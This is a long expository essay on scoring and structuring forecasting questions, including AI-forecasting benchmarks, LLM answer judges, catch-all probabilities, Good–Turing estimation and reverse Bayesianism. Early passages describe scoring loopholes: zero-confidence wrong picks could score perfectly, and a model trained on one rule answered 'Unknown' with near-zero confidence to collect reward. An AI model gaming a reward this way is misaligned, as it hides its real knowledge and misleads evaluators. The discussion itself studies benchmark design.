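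Suppose the forecaster believes that an answer has probability p of being right. The expected score is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term penalizes misreporting and is zero only when q = p. An honest report therefore has an expected score of p², which is higher for more likely answers. So the best strategy is to name the most likely answer and state one's true confidence in it. If a forecaster's top two answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.35, the expected score is 0.16 for naming the first with confidence 0.4, 0.1225 for naming the second with confidence 0.35, and 0.07 for naming the first with confidence 0.7.

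This result no longer holds if the formula changes slightly. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, scores multiple-choice answers by the confidence c in the chosen option. The penalty is (1 − c)² if the option is right and c² if it is wrong, so lower is better. An honest forecaster who picks an option with probability p expects a penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for a 40% chance and about 0.02 for a 2% chance. A forecaster could therefore get a perfect score by picking an option that is certainly wrong and giving it zero confidence. The benchmark also reports accuracy, which would reveal this strategy. The formula used by Chandak and colleagues gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracts the same penalty. The added point makes the likeliest answer the best one to name.

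Even so, the incentive to guess is weak when nobody knows much. A best guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.0025, and "Unknown" with zero confidence scores 0. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. Chandak and colleagues therefore added a second point for a right answer, which changes the expected reward to p + p² − (q − p)², where p is the chance that the answer is right and q is the stated confidence. The model still does best by stating its true confidence, but the 5% guess now has an expected reward of 0.0525. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved. Rewarding accuracy alone did not work either, because confidence then had no effect on the reward. The model's average score ended up below zero, which is lower than if it had always answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

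### The probability nobody reports

The formula treats the forecaster as giving zero probability to every answer except the one named. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is technically incorrect and that a forecaster should ideally report every guess with some probability. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) does this by letting agents submit up to five free-text answers to each question, with probabilities that add up to at most one. The score is one minus the Brier score, which includes a term for the true answer even if the agent did not name it.

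Goel and colleagues illustrate their rule with two forecasts for the February 2026 Super Bowl, which the Seattle Seahawks won. The table lists both, adds a third, and shows what each would have scored if the forecaster could report only the top answer.

| Forecast | Score with several answers | Score with the top answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Seahawks 0.55, Chiefs 0.25, 49ers 0.10 | 0.725 | 0.798 |
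| Chiefs 0.55, Bills 0.20, Seahawks 0.15, 49ers 0.10 | −0.075 | −0.303 |
| Chiefs 0.55, Bills 0.45 | −0.505 | −0.303 |

The second forecaster gave the winner a 15% chance and the third gave it none, but they get the same score because each submitted only one answer. The scores therefore don't show who considered the outcome a real possibility. Losing this information can be serious for decisions about AI. A forecaster might think that a company will stop releasing models because of a shortage of money (35%) or a safety problem (30%). If the forecaster submits only "shortage of money, 35%", the people responsible for safety never learn about the 30%.

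The rule for several answers is also strictly proper. If π stands for the forecaster's true probabilities for the named answers and p for the reported ones, the expected score is the sum of π² minus the sum of (p − π)², which is highest when p = π. With one answer, this reduces to the formula above. If forecasters reserve some probability for outcomes they cannot name, their reported probabilities add up to less than 100%, as in the first forecast in the table, which is missing 10%. The rule gives them no reason to hide this shortfall.

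That shortfall scores nothing, however, even if an outcome the forecaster didn't name happens. The instructions also forbid answers such as "Other". This makes sense when forecasters write their own lists, because otherwise anyone could submit "Other" with 100% confidence and be right every time. A catch-all works as an answer to bet on only when someone other than the forecaster decides what it excludes.

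Goel and colleagues replayed the news from January to March 2026 day by day and let agents revise their forecasts on 330 questions. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, ended with 25% of its top answers correct, and many others scored worse than they would have by making no predictions. Of GPT-5.5's wrong final answers, 27% had a confidence of at least 50%.

Another agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro, often predicted that nothing would happen, with answers such as "no new appointment". It lost points partly because questions generated from news articles usually concern something that did happen, so "nothing" is rarely the right answer. A forecaster trained on such questions could learn to give too little probability to the status quo, which matters because many AI questions are about whether something will happen at all.

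### Open-ended questions before the event

*FutureX* (2025) avoids that hindsight by asking questions before the events happen. It collects questions from 195 websites, records the agents' predictions, and searches the web for the outcome after the resolution date. According to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), FutureX has four levels: single-choice questions with few options, questions with several correct answers, open-ended questions about things that change little, and open-ended questions about things that change a lot. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) report the official results for three weeks in September 2026 in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. The table averages those results for four of the models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

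| Model | Single choice | Several correct answers | Open-ended, low volatility | Open-ended, high volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 85 | 75 | 37 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80 | 66 | 37 | 48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 78 | 70 | 31 | 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 68 | 28 | 43 |
| Random choice | 39 | 20 | none | none |

Scores on the open-ended questions are much lower, but the comparison favors questions with listed options, since picking at random scores 39 on the single-choice ones. The four levels also ask about different events. Weekly results vary widely because each week has only 63 to 74 questions across all levels. For example, GPT-5.5's weekly scores on the high-volatility questions were 50, 20 and 59. Chai and colleagues left both open-ended levels out of their main comparison because their work is about forecasting probabilities.

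### Matching an answer to the truth

When there are thousands of typed answers, another language model usually judges whether each one is right. The judge is given the question, the answer and a reference answer, which here comes from the article. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that multiple-choice tests and judges without a reference answer both agree poorly with human graders. Chandak and colleagues used different judges in training and testing, so that the trained model could not score well in testing by fitting the first judge's quirks. The two judges agreed on about 97% of answers, and the researchers agreed with the grading more than 95% of the time when they checked 207 questions by hand.

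Most disagreements come from how specific an answer is. FutureSim instructs its judge to accept an answer that means the same as the reference in different words, or one that is more specific, such as "David Raya" for "Raya", and to reject one that is vaguer, such as "a goalkeeper". This works well for names but badly for explanations. Suppose the reference answer for why a company stopped releasing models is "government order". "Court order" is more specific and passes, even if the order came from a regulator. If the reference is "regulator's order", "government order" is too vague and fails. Forecasters therefore have to guess how the reference will be worded as well as what will happen. A question writer can help by stating the required level of detail, such as "name the branch of government".

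When forecasters can give several answers, a different problem arises if some of them mean the same thing. Someone who gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two names for the same company would score 0.5 if the judge counted both as right separately, but 1 if the judge merged them. Goel and colleagues use a model to group equivalent answers before scoring.

Matching errors also change what an honest forecaster should report. Suppose the judge rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. An answer with probability p of being right then passes with probability

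0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p.

The scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting this number instead of p. If an answer has a 90% chance, the number is 86%, a small change, but if it has a 2% chance, the number is 6.8%, more than three times as high. Free text with an automatic judge is therefore a poor way to measure small probabilities.

### Numbers and dates with open ends

Numeric questions need no judge to interpret the answer, and a scale can cover every possible value. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, the forecaster draws a probability curve over a range the question writer chooses. If an end of the range is open, the forecaster can put some of the probability beyond it.

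Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), for example, asks when an AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems with a prize of $1 million each, and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. The range runs from 2030 to 2070 and is open at both ends. Whoever resolves the question would have to decide whether a proof that a mathematician guided counts as the work of an AI "operating independently". The combined forecast of 14 people put 39.3% of the probability before 2030 and 7.4% after 2070, with a median of December 2033.

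According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, if the true value falls inside the range, the score is the logarithm of the height of the curve at that value. With the width of the range set to 1, a flat curve across it has a height of 1 and scores 0. Metaculus adds 0.01 to every curve so that no forecast can score minus infinity. If the true value lies beyond an end, Metaculus scores the forecast like a yes/no question about whether the value would land there, so only the total probability beyond that end matters.

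The table applies this to the combined forecast, assuming the scale is linear in years and the probability is spread evenly within each period.

| When it happens | Probability | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 39.3% | −0.93 |
| January 2030 to December 2033 | 10.7% | +0.09 |
| December 2033 to June 2046 | 25% | −0.22 |
| June 2046 to the end of 2069 | 17.6% | −1.21 |
| 2070 or later, or never | 7.4% | −2.60 |

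It looks odd that an outcome with a probability of 39.3% scores worse than one with 10.7%. The difference arises because the scores inside the range are for a height, which can be more than 1, and those beyond it are for a probability, which cannot. The rule is still proper. Take a range that is open only at the upper end. Let r be the believed probability of a value beyond it and t the reported one, and let g be the reported curve inside the range, rescaled so that its area is 1. The height at a point x is (1 − t)g(x), and the expected score is

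r ln t + (1 − r) ln(1 − t) + (1 − r) × (the expected value of ln g(x) inside the range).

The first two terms are the expected log score for a yes/no question, which is highest at t = r. The last term does not depend on t and is highest when the curve matches the forecaster's beliefs. So a forecaster maximizes their expected score by reporting both t and the curve honestly.

An open end combines all the probability beyond it into one number, so the choice of range matters. Here 39.3% of the probability lies before 2030, so the forecast's lower quartile is known only as "before January 2030". The question opened in October 2024, and the forecast doesn't show whether forecasters expected the result in 2026 or 2029. A range starting in 2024 would have shown this, and its lower end could have been closed because the event could not happen before the question opened. Metaculus' *When will an AI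 agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024), about a puzzle video game, is open only at the upper end, with 2.5% of the probability after the start of 2040.

### Room for "never"

If a date question is closed at the upper end, the forecaster has to assume that the event will happen before the range ends. But an AI might never solve a Millennium Prize Problem, for example because people solve the remaining ones first. An open upper end lets forecasters assign probability to that outcome.

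Leaving out "never" distorts the median date, the most commonly quoted number. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a milestone never arrives. If it does arrive, it is equally likely to come within five years or later, and its chance of arriving in each year, if it hasn't already, is constant. On a closed range, the forecaster can report only the timing of arrival, with a median of five years. If the range has room for "never", the median is the date by which the total probability of arrival reaches 50%. By then the milestone must have arrived in 0.5/0.6, or 83%, of the cases in which it ever does, which takes almost 13 years. If the probability of "never" is more than half, there is no median date.

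An open-ended range does not distinguish an event that happens after the range ends from one that never happens. In the Millennium question, 2071 and never both count as after the end of the range, because on 1 January 2070 people will know only that the event has not happened yet. A forecaster who wants to tell readers how likely each one is has to do so in words, since no platform could ever score a forecast of "never" with no deadline.

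A question about when a milestone will be reached can resolve on any day if it is reached, but "not by 2070" can be confirmed only at the end. Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over time. If it stopped counting when the question resolved, forecasters could gain by predicting an early date and then moving it back. The platform therefore gives every day between an early resolution and the scheduled close a score of 0. This discourages that strategy but makes the reward small. If the Millennium question resolved in January 2030, the score would cover 5.25 of the 45.25 years it was due to stay open, so even a perfect forecaster would keep only about 12% of their average score from the time it was open.

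### When to do without a list

Free text is better than a list with a catch-all when there are many possible answers, each has a short name, and exactly one will be right, as with the question of which company will next release the top-ranked model. Free text is especially useful for finding candidates, because forecasters cannot rely on the writer's suggestions or give each of them equal probability. A list is better when readers need the probability of a particular outcome, when the answers are explanations instead of names, or when "nothing happens" is likely. The writer can also combine the two methods by having one group answer in free text, building a list from their answers, and having a second group assign probabilities to the listed answers and a catch-all.

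For quantities and dates, an open-ended range is almost always better than a list of intervals. It leaves no gaps, and it does not encourage forecasters to give every interval the same probability. But it only covers surprises in the value itself. If a question asks for the best score on an AI benchmark in 2028 and the organisers withdraw the benchmark in 2027, no score describes the outcome, however high or low. A question writer who thinks this could happen should ask a separate yes/no question about whether the benchmark will still exist.

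## How much probability to give to outcomes nobody has named

A catch-all needs a probability, and people who see a list usually set it too low, as the students did with the car that would not start. Forecasters can do better by counting how often unlisted outcomes occurred in comparable past cases. If no such record exists, they have to reason about ideas nobody has had yet, and statisticians and philosophers have argued for more than 60 years about whether probability theory can handle such ideas.

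### Counting past surprises

The simplest estimate is the surprise rate, the share of past questions of the same kind that ended in an answer nobody had listed. If 3 of 40 earlier questions ended that way, the rate is 7.5%. A record this short is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 20%.

If past questions produced no surprises, the observed rate is zero, but a forecaster who reports zero risks a log score of minus infinity. In *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992), Zabell describes the classical remedy, Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times in N trials, the rule gives it a probability of (s + 1)/(N + 2) on the next trial. That is 4.5% after no surprises in 20 questions, and 9.5% after 3 surprises in 40. The rule starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so its estimate is probably too high when the record is short and the lists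 were good.

No forecasting platform or tournament appears to publish its surprise rate, so forecasters have to count surprises themselves. If a platform adds an answer while a question is open, the final list won't show that the outcome was missing at the start. If a platform annuls a question because no listed answer fits, the surprise is left out of the results. The count should therefore use each list as it stood on the first day and include questions annulled for this reason. It should also compare lists of similar length, since a list of three companies will miss the winner more often than a list of twelve.

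A forecaster with no past questions to go on can still count the candidates left off the list. Suppose a list names five companies that might top a ranking, and 25 unlisted companies could also do it, each with a sixth of the chance of a listed one. Together, the unlisted companies have 25/6, or about 4.2, times the chance of one listed company, while the five listed companies have 5 times that chance, so "Other" deserves about 45%. If only two unlisted companies could do it, "Other" deserves about 6%. This method covers only candidates the forecaster can think of when prompted, so the result is a minimum.

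### Types seen only once

Many AI topics have a record of past events but not of past forecasting questions. Suppose someone has catalogued 50 incidents in which an AI system caused harm and sorted them into 15 types.

| How often the type has occurred | Number of types | Number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 6 | 6 |
| Twice | 4 | 8 |
| Three times | 2 | 6 |
| Ten times | 3 | 30 |

The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of incidents. Here it is 6/50, or 12%.

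An incident in the catalogue would have been new to someone who knew only the other 49 only if none of those shares its type. Six incidents, or 12% of the catalogue, meet that condition.

The algebra confirms this. A type with probability p is still unseen after n incidents with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected total probability of unseen types is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all types. A type appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all types and dividing by n gives the expected share of incidents whose type appears only once, which is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. That sum is also the expected total probability of unseen types after n − 1 incidents.

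Alan Turing and his statistical assistant I. J. Good worked on the problem in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Good published the estimate in 1953. Statisticians have since used related methods to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), biologists use the probability of unseen types to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

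In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) asked a language model "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" 15 times. It answered Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Three of the 15 responses were answers that appeared only once, so the estimated probability of an answer outside these six is 3/15, or 20%. The true probability in their worked example was 21%. The close match is partly luck, because one more or one fewer answer seen only once would have moved the estimate by almost 7 points.

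*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error of the estimate can reach about 0.61/n for the least favourable set of types, where n is the number of incidents. With 50 incidents, that is a typical error of 11 percentage points, nearly as large as the 12% estimate. Reducing the typical error to 1 point would take about 6,100 incidents. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction for small samples that pulls the estimate towards 50%. At the settings they used, it could not raise 12% above 12.6%, so it makes little difference for a catalogue this small.

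### What the 12% leaves out

The 12% covers only types missing from the catalogue, but a question's list may also omit many types that the catalogue contains. If the question names only the three common types, the other twelve known types also belong in "Other". Those twelve account for 20 of the 50 incidents, or 40%. Multiplying that by 0.88, to leave 12% for new types, gives about 35%, so "Other" should get about 35% + 12% = 47%.

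The estimate also depends on how finely the catalogue divides incidents into types. If two of the types seen once are "an email tricked the AI agent" and "a web page tricked the AI agent", an editor might merge them into one type seen twice. That leaves four types seen once, and the estimate drops to 8% even though the incidents are the same. The catalogue's categories should therefore be about as broad as the answers on the question's list.

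A 12% chance for the next incident does not say how many new types a year will bring. For that, Vipulanandan and colleagues give a formula that Good published with Toulmin. If the catalogue is due to grow by a fraction t, the expected number of new types is

t × (types seen once) − t² × (types seen twice) + t³ × (types seen three times) − …

Ten more incidents make t equal to 0.2, and the formula gives 1.2 − 0.16 + 0.016, or about 1.06 new types. The formula works well until the catalogue doubles. Beyond that, the powers of t dominate the estimate. With 100 more incidents, t is 2, and the formula multiplies the number of types seen ten times by 1,024.

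If a catalogue has no types seen exactly once, the estimate is zero, even if a rare disaster that has never happened has a 1% chance. More data would not always solve this. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports a proof that no method can reliably estimate the unseen probability, with an error that is small relative to its true size, for every possible set of types. A method that does so has to assume something about how common rare types are. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that the usual results cover only the total probability of everything unseen. The count can't show whether the 12% consists of a hundred minor faults or includes one catastrophe.

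### Betting on patterns instead of names

Good–Turing uses only the types seen once, while another family of rules uses the number of types found so far. This family comes with a theory of what a rational person could believe about things she has never thought of. Zabell traces it to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who in 1838 proposed reserving a place for "new species not yet observed". In the simplest version, with no types known beforehand, the chance after n cases that the next one is of a new type is 1/(n + 1).

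De Morgan gave no clear justification for his rule, but Zabell later supplied one, building on work by J. F. C. Kingman in the 1970s. Even when people cannot conceive of a type in advance, they can assign a probability to a pattern, such as "the third incident will be of the same type as the first". The central assumption is that patterns of the same shape are equally probable. With three incidents, "the first two match and the third differs" is as likely as "the last two match and the first differs", since each consists of one pair and one single. Statisticians call such beliefs *partition exchangeable*. De Morgan's rule follows from the standard way of representing ignorance within that framework.

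A more flexible rule has two parameters, θ and α. After n cases and k types, the chance that the next case is new is

(θ + αk) / (θ + n),

and the chance that it is a particular type already seen m times is (m − α)/(θ + n). One can picture an urn that starts with a single black ball of weight θ. Drawing the black ball means a new type has appeared, and the person puts it back along with extra black weight α and a ball of a new colour with weight 1 − α. Drawing a coloured ball means a known type has recurred, and the person puts it back with another ball of that colour. Each draw therefore adds a weight of 1, and each new type adds α to the black weight. A high α means that past novelty strongly suggests more novelty to come.

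With 20 incidents of 6 types, θ = 1 and α = 0.3, the chance that the next incident is of a new type is (1 + 1.8)/21, or about 13%. A type seen once has a 3.3% chance of being next, and a type seen eight times has a 36.7% chance. The table applies several rules to the same 20 incidents, assuming the six types occurred 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times.

| Rule | Calculation | Chance that the next type is new |
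|---|---|---|
| De Morgan (θ = 1, α = 0) | 1/21 | 4.8% |
| Good–Turing | 2/20 | 10.0% |
| Two parameters (θ = 1, α = 0.3) | 2.8/21 | 13.3% |
| Two parameters (θ = 1, α = 0.6) | 4.6/21 | 21.9% |
| Kuipers (δ = 2) | 7/22 | 31.8% |

The philosopher Theo Kuipers proposed the rule in the last row in 1973. Its formula is (k + δ/2)/(n + δ). When δ = 2, this is Laplace's rule with each type's first appearance counted as a surprise. Under the two-parameter rule, new types become rarer as the record grows and eventually almost stop appearing. Zabell notes that in Kuipers's system the probability of a new type does not fall to zero.

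The choice of rule depends on whether the number of types seen once matters. The two-parameter rule ignores that number. It would still give 13.3% if one type had occurred 15 times and five types once each, or if all six types had occurred three or four times. Good–Turing gives 25% in the first case and 0% in the second. New types do seem more likely when many types have occurred only once than when all have recurred, which favours Good–Turing, but its estimate can change a lot after a single incident. For a short record, it makes sense to calculate both and treat the gap between them as a measure of how little the record shows.

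### Where the parameters come from

A forecaster with a long record can choose the values of θ and α that would have predicted it best. If the record is short, the values have to express a belief, and Schipper (2022) shows in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* how to infer that belief from a person's bets. The person cannot bet on a type they have never heard of, but they can bet that the next case will be new.

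Schipper proves that a person who maximises expected utility follows the two-parameter rule exactly when her bets meet four conditions. She values bets on patterns of the same shape equally, and she rules out no pattern. The price she will pay for a bet that the next case will be of a known type depends only on how often that type has occurred and the total number of cases so far, and the price for a bet that it will be of a new type depends only on the number of types and cases so far.

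Two prices are then enough to determine θ and α. Suppose she is risk-neutral and there have been three incidents, one of type A followed by two of type B. She would pay 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the fourth incident is of a new type, and 17.5 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is type A. Under the rule, these prices equal (θ + 2α)/(θ + 3) and (1 − α)/(θ + 3), and the only solution is θ = 1 and α = 0.3.

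Small changes in the prices can change the result a good deal. If she would pay 20 cents for the ticket on A, the solution becomes θ = 2 and α = 0, and the chance of novelty after 20 incidents of 6 types drops from 13% to 9%. Few people could say with confidence whether a ticket was worth 17.5 or 20 cents, so the method is better for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent than for finding the right number.

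### Whether the next case resembles the last

Good–Turing and the two-parameter rule both assume that cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Schipper states the condition as a sampling procedure that does not change from one draw to the next. A biologist who keeps setting the same traps in the same forest comes close to that. AI incidents probably do not, for several reasons:

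- New models can do things that older ones could not, which creates new types of incident.
- Developers fix known faults, so familiar types recur less often than the record suggests.
- A new reporting law can flood a catalogue with minor incidents of familiar types, which makes novelty look rarer.
- One flaw in a widely used model can cause many incidents at once.

The last problem can change the estimate a lot. If each of the three common types in the catalogue of 50 came from a single flaw, counting each set of ten incidents as one event would leave 23 events. Nine of these would be the only one of their type, so the estimate would rise from 12% to 39%.

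A forecaster can test for change over time by checking when the six one-off types appeared. If the order of incidents were random, all six would fall in the later half of the catalogue only about 1.1% of the time, so finding them all there would be good evidence that new types are appearing more often. At least 6 of the latest 25 incidents would then have been new types when they happened, and that rate of 24% would be a better guide than 12%. But 25 incidents is a small sample, and even a recent rate becomes outdated if the next generation of models differs from this one as much as this one did from the last.

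The rules also have no data to use when an event can happen only once, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Forecasters can look at the surprise rate for other technologies, but they then have to guess which technologies are similar.

### Evidence and "something else"

Even a good starting probability for the catch-all is hard to update when evidence arrives. In Bayes' theorem, each hypothesis has a *prior*, its probability before the evidence, and a *likelihood*, the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. A hypothesis's new probability is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products for all the hypotheses. The list of hypotheses has to be complete, and the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that scientists complete it with a "catchall" hypothesis that none of the named ones is true.

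Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, considers how likely a piece of evidence is if the truth is something nobody has thought of. He calls the question "utterly intractable", because answering it would require predicting the future history of science. In a forecasting question, the catch-all outcome might cover anything from a cyberattack to a founder's illness, and the evidence would have a different likelihood under each.

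Suppose a company stops releasing models without saying why, and reporters then learn that it is still buying computing power. Let x be the unknown probability of that news if the reason for stopping is unlisted.

| Reason for the halt | Prior | Likelihood of the news | New probability if x = 0 | New probability if x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government order | 30% | 0.6 | 46% | 37% |
| Safety problem | 40% | 0.5 | 51% | 41% |
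| Shortage of money or computing power | 20% | 0.05 | 3% | 2% |
| Something else | 10% | x | 0% | 20% |

The ratio between the probabilities of any two named reasons does not depend on x. A safety problem is 1.11 times as likely as a government order in both columns, because Bayes' theorem divides both probabilities by the same sum, which cancels in the ratio. Salmon recommends comparing theories this way. The ratio is enough for deciding which named reason to investigate first, but not for any decision that depends on the probability of a safety problem itself.

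The table also shows that a forecaster can put limits on the catch-all's probability without knowing its likelihood. With a prior of 10%, its probability after the news is between 0% and 20%. The range becomes too wide to be useful when the news is unlikely under every named reason. If the news had a probability of 0.001 under each, the catch-all could end up anywhere from 0% to 99%.

Shimony went further and advised against giving the catch-all any prior. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) develops that advice with the example of a food inspector, who believes that 1% of dishes carry salmonella in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five dishes she tests are positive. Even if she leaves the catch-all's prior and likelihood as symbols without values, the evidence favours "careless" over "careful" by 20⁵, or 3.2 million to one. Yet even a careless kitchen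 would produce five positives only about once in 3,000 tries. That makes her think of a third explanation, contaminated test strips, which would produce five positives every time.

Evidence that fits every named hypothesis badly can show that the list is incomplete, but not how much probability the missing hypotheses should get. If a forecaster has listed three reasons for a halt and each new report fits all three badly, the forecaster should give more probability to the catch-all for unlisted reasons. How much of the catch-all's probability should move to a newly named reason is a question about revising beliefs.

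### How small is ε?

Statisticians argued about this in a discussion published in 1962, which the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reprints in part. George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to one only if the list includes every possible hypothesis, and that no scientist can list them all. Leonard Savage answered that one can always add "something else", and that its probability, though poorly defined, is usually "definitely very small". Dennis Lindley said he would call that probability ε and state everything else conditional on the truth being on the list. Barnard replied that the choice of letter has "an emotional significance", and that ε might be anything up to 1.

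Barnard's further point applies to forecasting. Suppose one forecaster gives "safety problem" a probability of one third on a list of three reasons, and another gives it one third on a list of ten. If each probability assumes that the true reason is on the list, the two are not comparable, because the shorter list is more likely to omit it. Lindley answered that one third still means the same odds in a bet, and Good added that the bet could be conditional, with stakes returned if the true reason is not on the list. That works for settling bets, but someone deciding whether to prepare for a safety problem needs the unconditional probability.

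A forecaster can satisfy both sides by publishing the probability that the answer is on the list separately from how that probability divides among the named answers. If the list gets 88% and "safety problem" gets half of that, its overall probability is 44%. A reader who would give the list only 70% can change the 44% to 35% without re-estimating the split. Savage's position also depended on being able to believe "in good faith" that something else was improbable. Surprise rates and Good–Turing estimates can test that belief, and a rate of 12% or 24% would be too high to support it.

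### Alternatives nobody has conceived

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that this problem undermines confidence in even the best scientific theories. Scientists have repeatedly chosen the best theory they could think of, and later scientists have found a better one that nobody had considered and that fitted the old evidence just as well. Today's scientists have probably missed such "unconceived alternatives" too.

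For example, Salmon describes how David Brewster, a leading British optician of the 1830s, still preferred the particle theory of light to the wave theory. Both theories had serious problems, and twentieth-century physics showed that neither was adequate. A poll of opticians in 1835 could have divided 100% between the two theories, leaving no share for the right answer.

Stanford's argument treats past scientists' failures to think of alternative theories as a surprise rate for science today. One objection is that past and present cases are not exchangeable. Far more scientists work today, with better instruments and more reward for original ideas, so they may miss fewer alternatives than their predecessors did. This objection is reasonable for old, crowded fields such as chemistry, but weaker for advanced AI, where the subject is new and the systems keep changing.

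Shimony's different defence, in *Vindication*, is that scientists should give every seriously proposed hypothesis a prior high enough for evidence to lead them to accept it. He thought they could recognise serious proposals by asking whether the circumstances that produced them had produced good guesses before. He also argued that nobody can learn anything if vague suspicion of unspecified errors is enough to discredit every test. This is a good reason to keep investigating the named answers, but it does not show that they deserve 99% of the probability.

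The most useful reply for forecasters is that an alternative nobody has thought of matters only if it changes the answer. In a comment under the blog post *G.A. Barnard*, the blog's author argues that an experiment that rules out an effect also rules out every theory that requires it, including theories nobody has proposed. Forecasting questions can use the same logic. "Will the company stop releasing models for at least a month?" covers halts for any reason, so a forecaster can use the record of past halts to answer it. The forecaster has to estimate ε only for "Why will it stop?", because the reason may be one nobody has imagined.

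## Revising a forecast when a new possibility appears

Suppose a forecaster is trying to explain why an AI company has stopped releasing models. She gives 62.5% to a government order and 37.5% to a safety problem that the company found itself, and she has thought of no other explanation. A colleague then mentions a dispute with the firm that supplies the company's computing power. She gives this 20%, which leaves 80% for the other two explanations. The best-known rule, called reverse Bayesianism, reduces both in the same proportion, to 50% and 30%. Economists have derived the rule from simple assumptions about choice, but philosophers disagree about whether it holds in general.

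### Why ordinary updating fails

When someone learns a fact E, conditionalisation changes the probability of a hypothesis H to P(H and E)/P(E). This can only remove possibilities and scale up the probabilities of the rest. Karni and Vierø object in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010; journal version 2013) that the set of possibilities people recognise often grows, as it did when Europeans discovered a new continent.

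The formula cannot produce a probability for the supply dispute because the forecaster never gave it one, so P(H and E) has no value. Giving it zero in retrospect doesn't help, because zero divided by any positive number is still zero, and the two old answers would still add up to 100% whatever she learned. If she gave zero to something and then saw it happen, she would have to divide by zero. A catch-all, such as 10% for "something else", would only partly help. It would give her a total for all the unnamed causes, but she could not use the formula to work out how much of it belongs to a supply dispute.

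### Why one list of states is not enough

Economists usually model knowledge with a *state space*, a set of complete descriptions of how the world might be. An event is a set of these states, and a person knows an event if it holds in every state she considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything, given some natural conditions. Take the share buyer from the earlier example, who has never thought of a lawsuit against the firm. The conditions are as follows:

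- If she is unaware of the lawsuit, she does not know of it, and she does not know that she does not know.
- She can never know "I am unaware of the lawsuit", because she would then have the lawsuit in mind.
- If she is unaware of the lawsuit, she is also unaware of her unawareness of it.
- She knows whatever is true in every state.

Suppose she is unaware of the lawsuit. Then she is also unaware of this unawareness, so she does not know that the sentence "she does not know that she is unaware of the lawsuit" is true. But she can never know that she is unaware of the lawsuit, so the sentence is true in every state. She knows whatever is true in every state, so she knows that this sentence is true, which is a contradiction.

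The model goes wrong because each state specifies everything, including whether there is a lawsuit, so the buyer knows truths that she lacks the concepts to express. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, replace the single space with many, one for each vocabulary. In a poor space, a state might specify only whether the firm's innovation succeeds. In a richer space, a state also specifies whether the lawsuit comes, and deleting that detail turns it into a state of the poorer space. The buyer's beliefs belong to the poorer space, whose states count neither as "lawsuit" nor as "no lawsuit". No sentence about the lawsuit is true in every state of that space, so the contradiction disappears. When the buyer becomes aware of the lawsuit, she moves to the richer space, which raises the question of how the probabilities there should relate to her old ones.

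### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø address this problem with a theory of choice. In their theory, a state assigns one of the consequences a person thinks possible to each action she can take, so two actions and two consequences give four states. If she discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, including the original four. If she instead discovers a third action, there are eight, because each original state splits in two. Columbus discovered a new consequence of sailing west. Fermi's nuclear chain reaction was a new action because it produced electricity and explosions, which people already knew, in a new way. In the terms used here, a new consequence is an expansion and a new action is a splitting.

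Karni and Vierø derive their rule for expansion from an assumption about bets. Suppose the forecaster values every dollar equally and gives 62.5% to a government order and 37.5% to a safety problem as the cause of the halt. She is indifferent between a ticket that pays $3 if the order caused it and one that pays $5 if the safety problem did, because each is worth $1.875 on average. Then she hears about the supply dispute. Neither ticket pays if the dispute is the cause, so Karni and Vierø assume that she remains indifferent. If her new probabilities are a for the order and b for the safety problem, then 3a = 5b. She has given the dispute 20%, so a + b = 0.8, which makes a 50% and b 30%.

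In general, the probabilities of any two old states keep the same ratio, and each old probability p becomes p(1 − ν), where ν is the probability of the new outcome. The rule gets its name because it runs conditionalisation in reverse. If the forecaster later ruled out the supply dispute, conditionalisation would return her probabilities from 50% and 30% to 62.5% and 37.5%.

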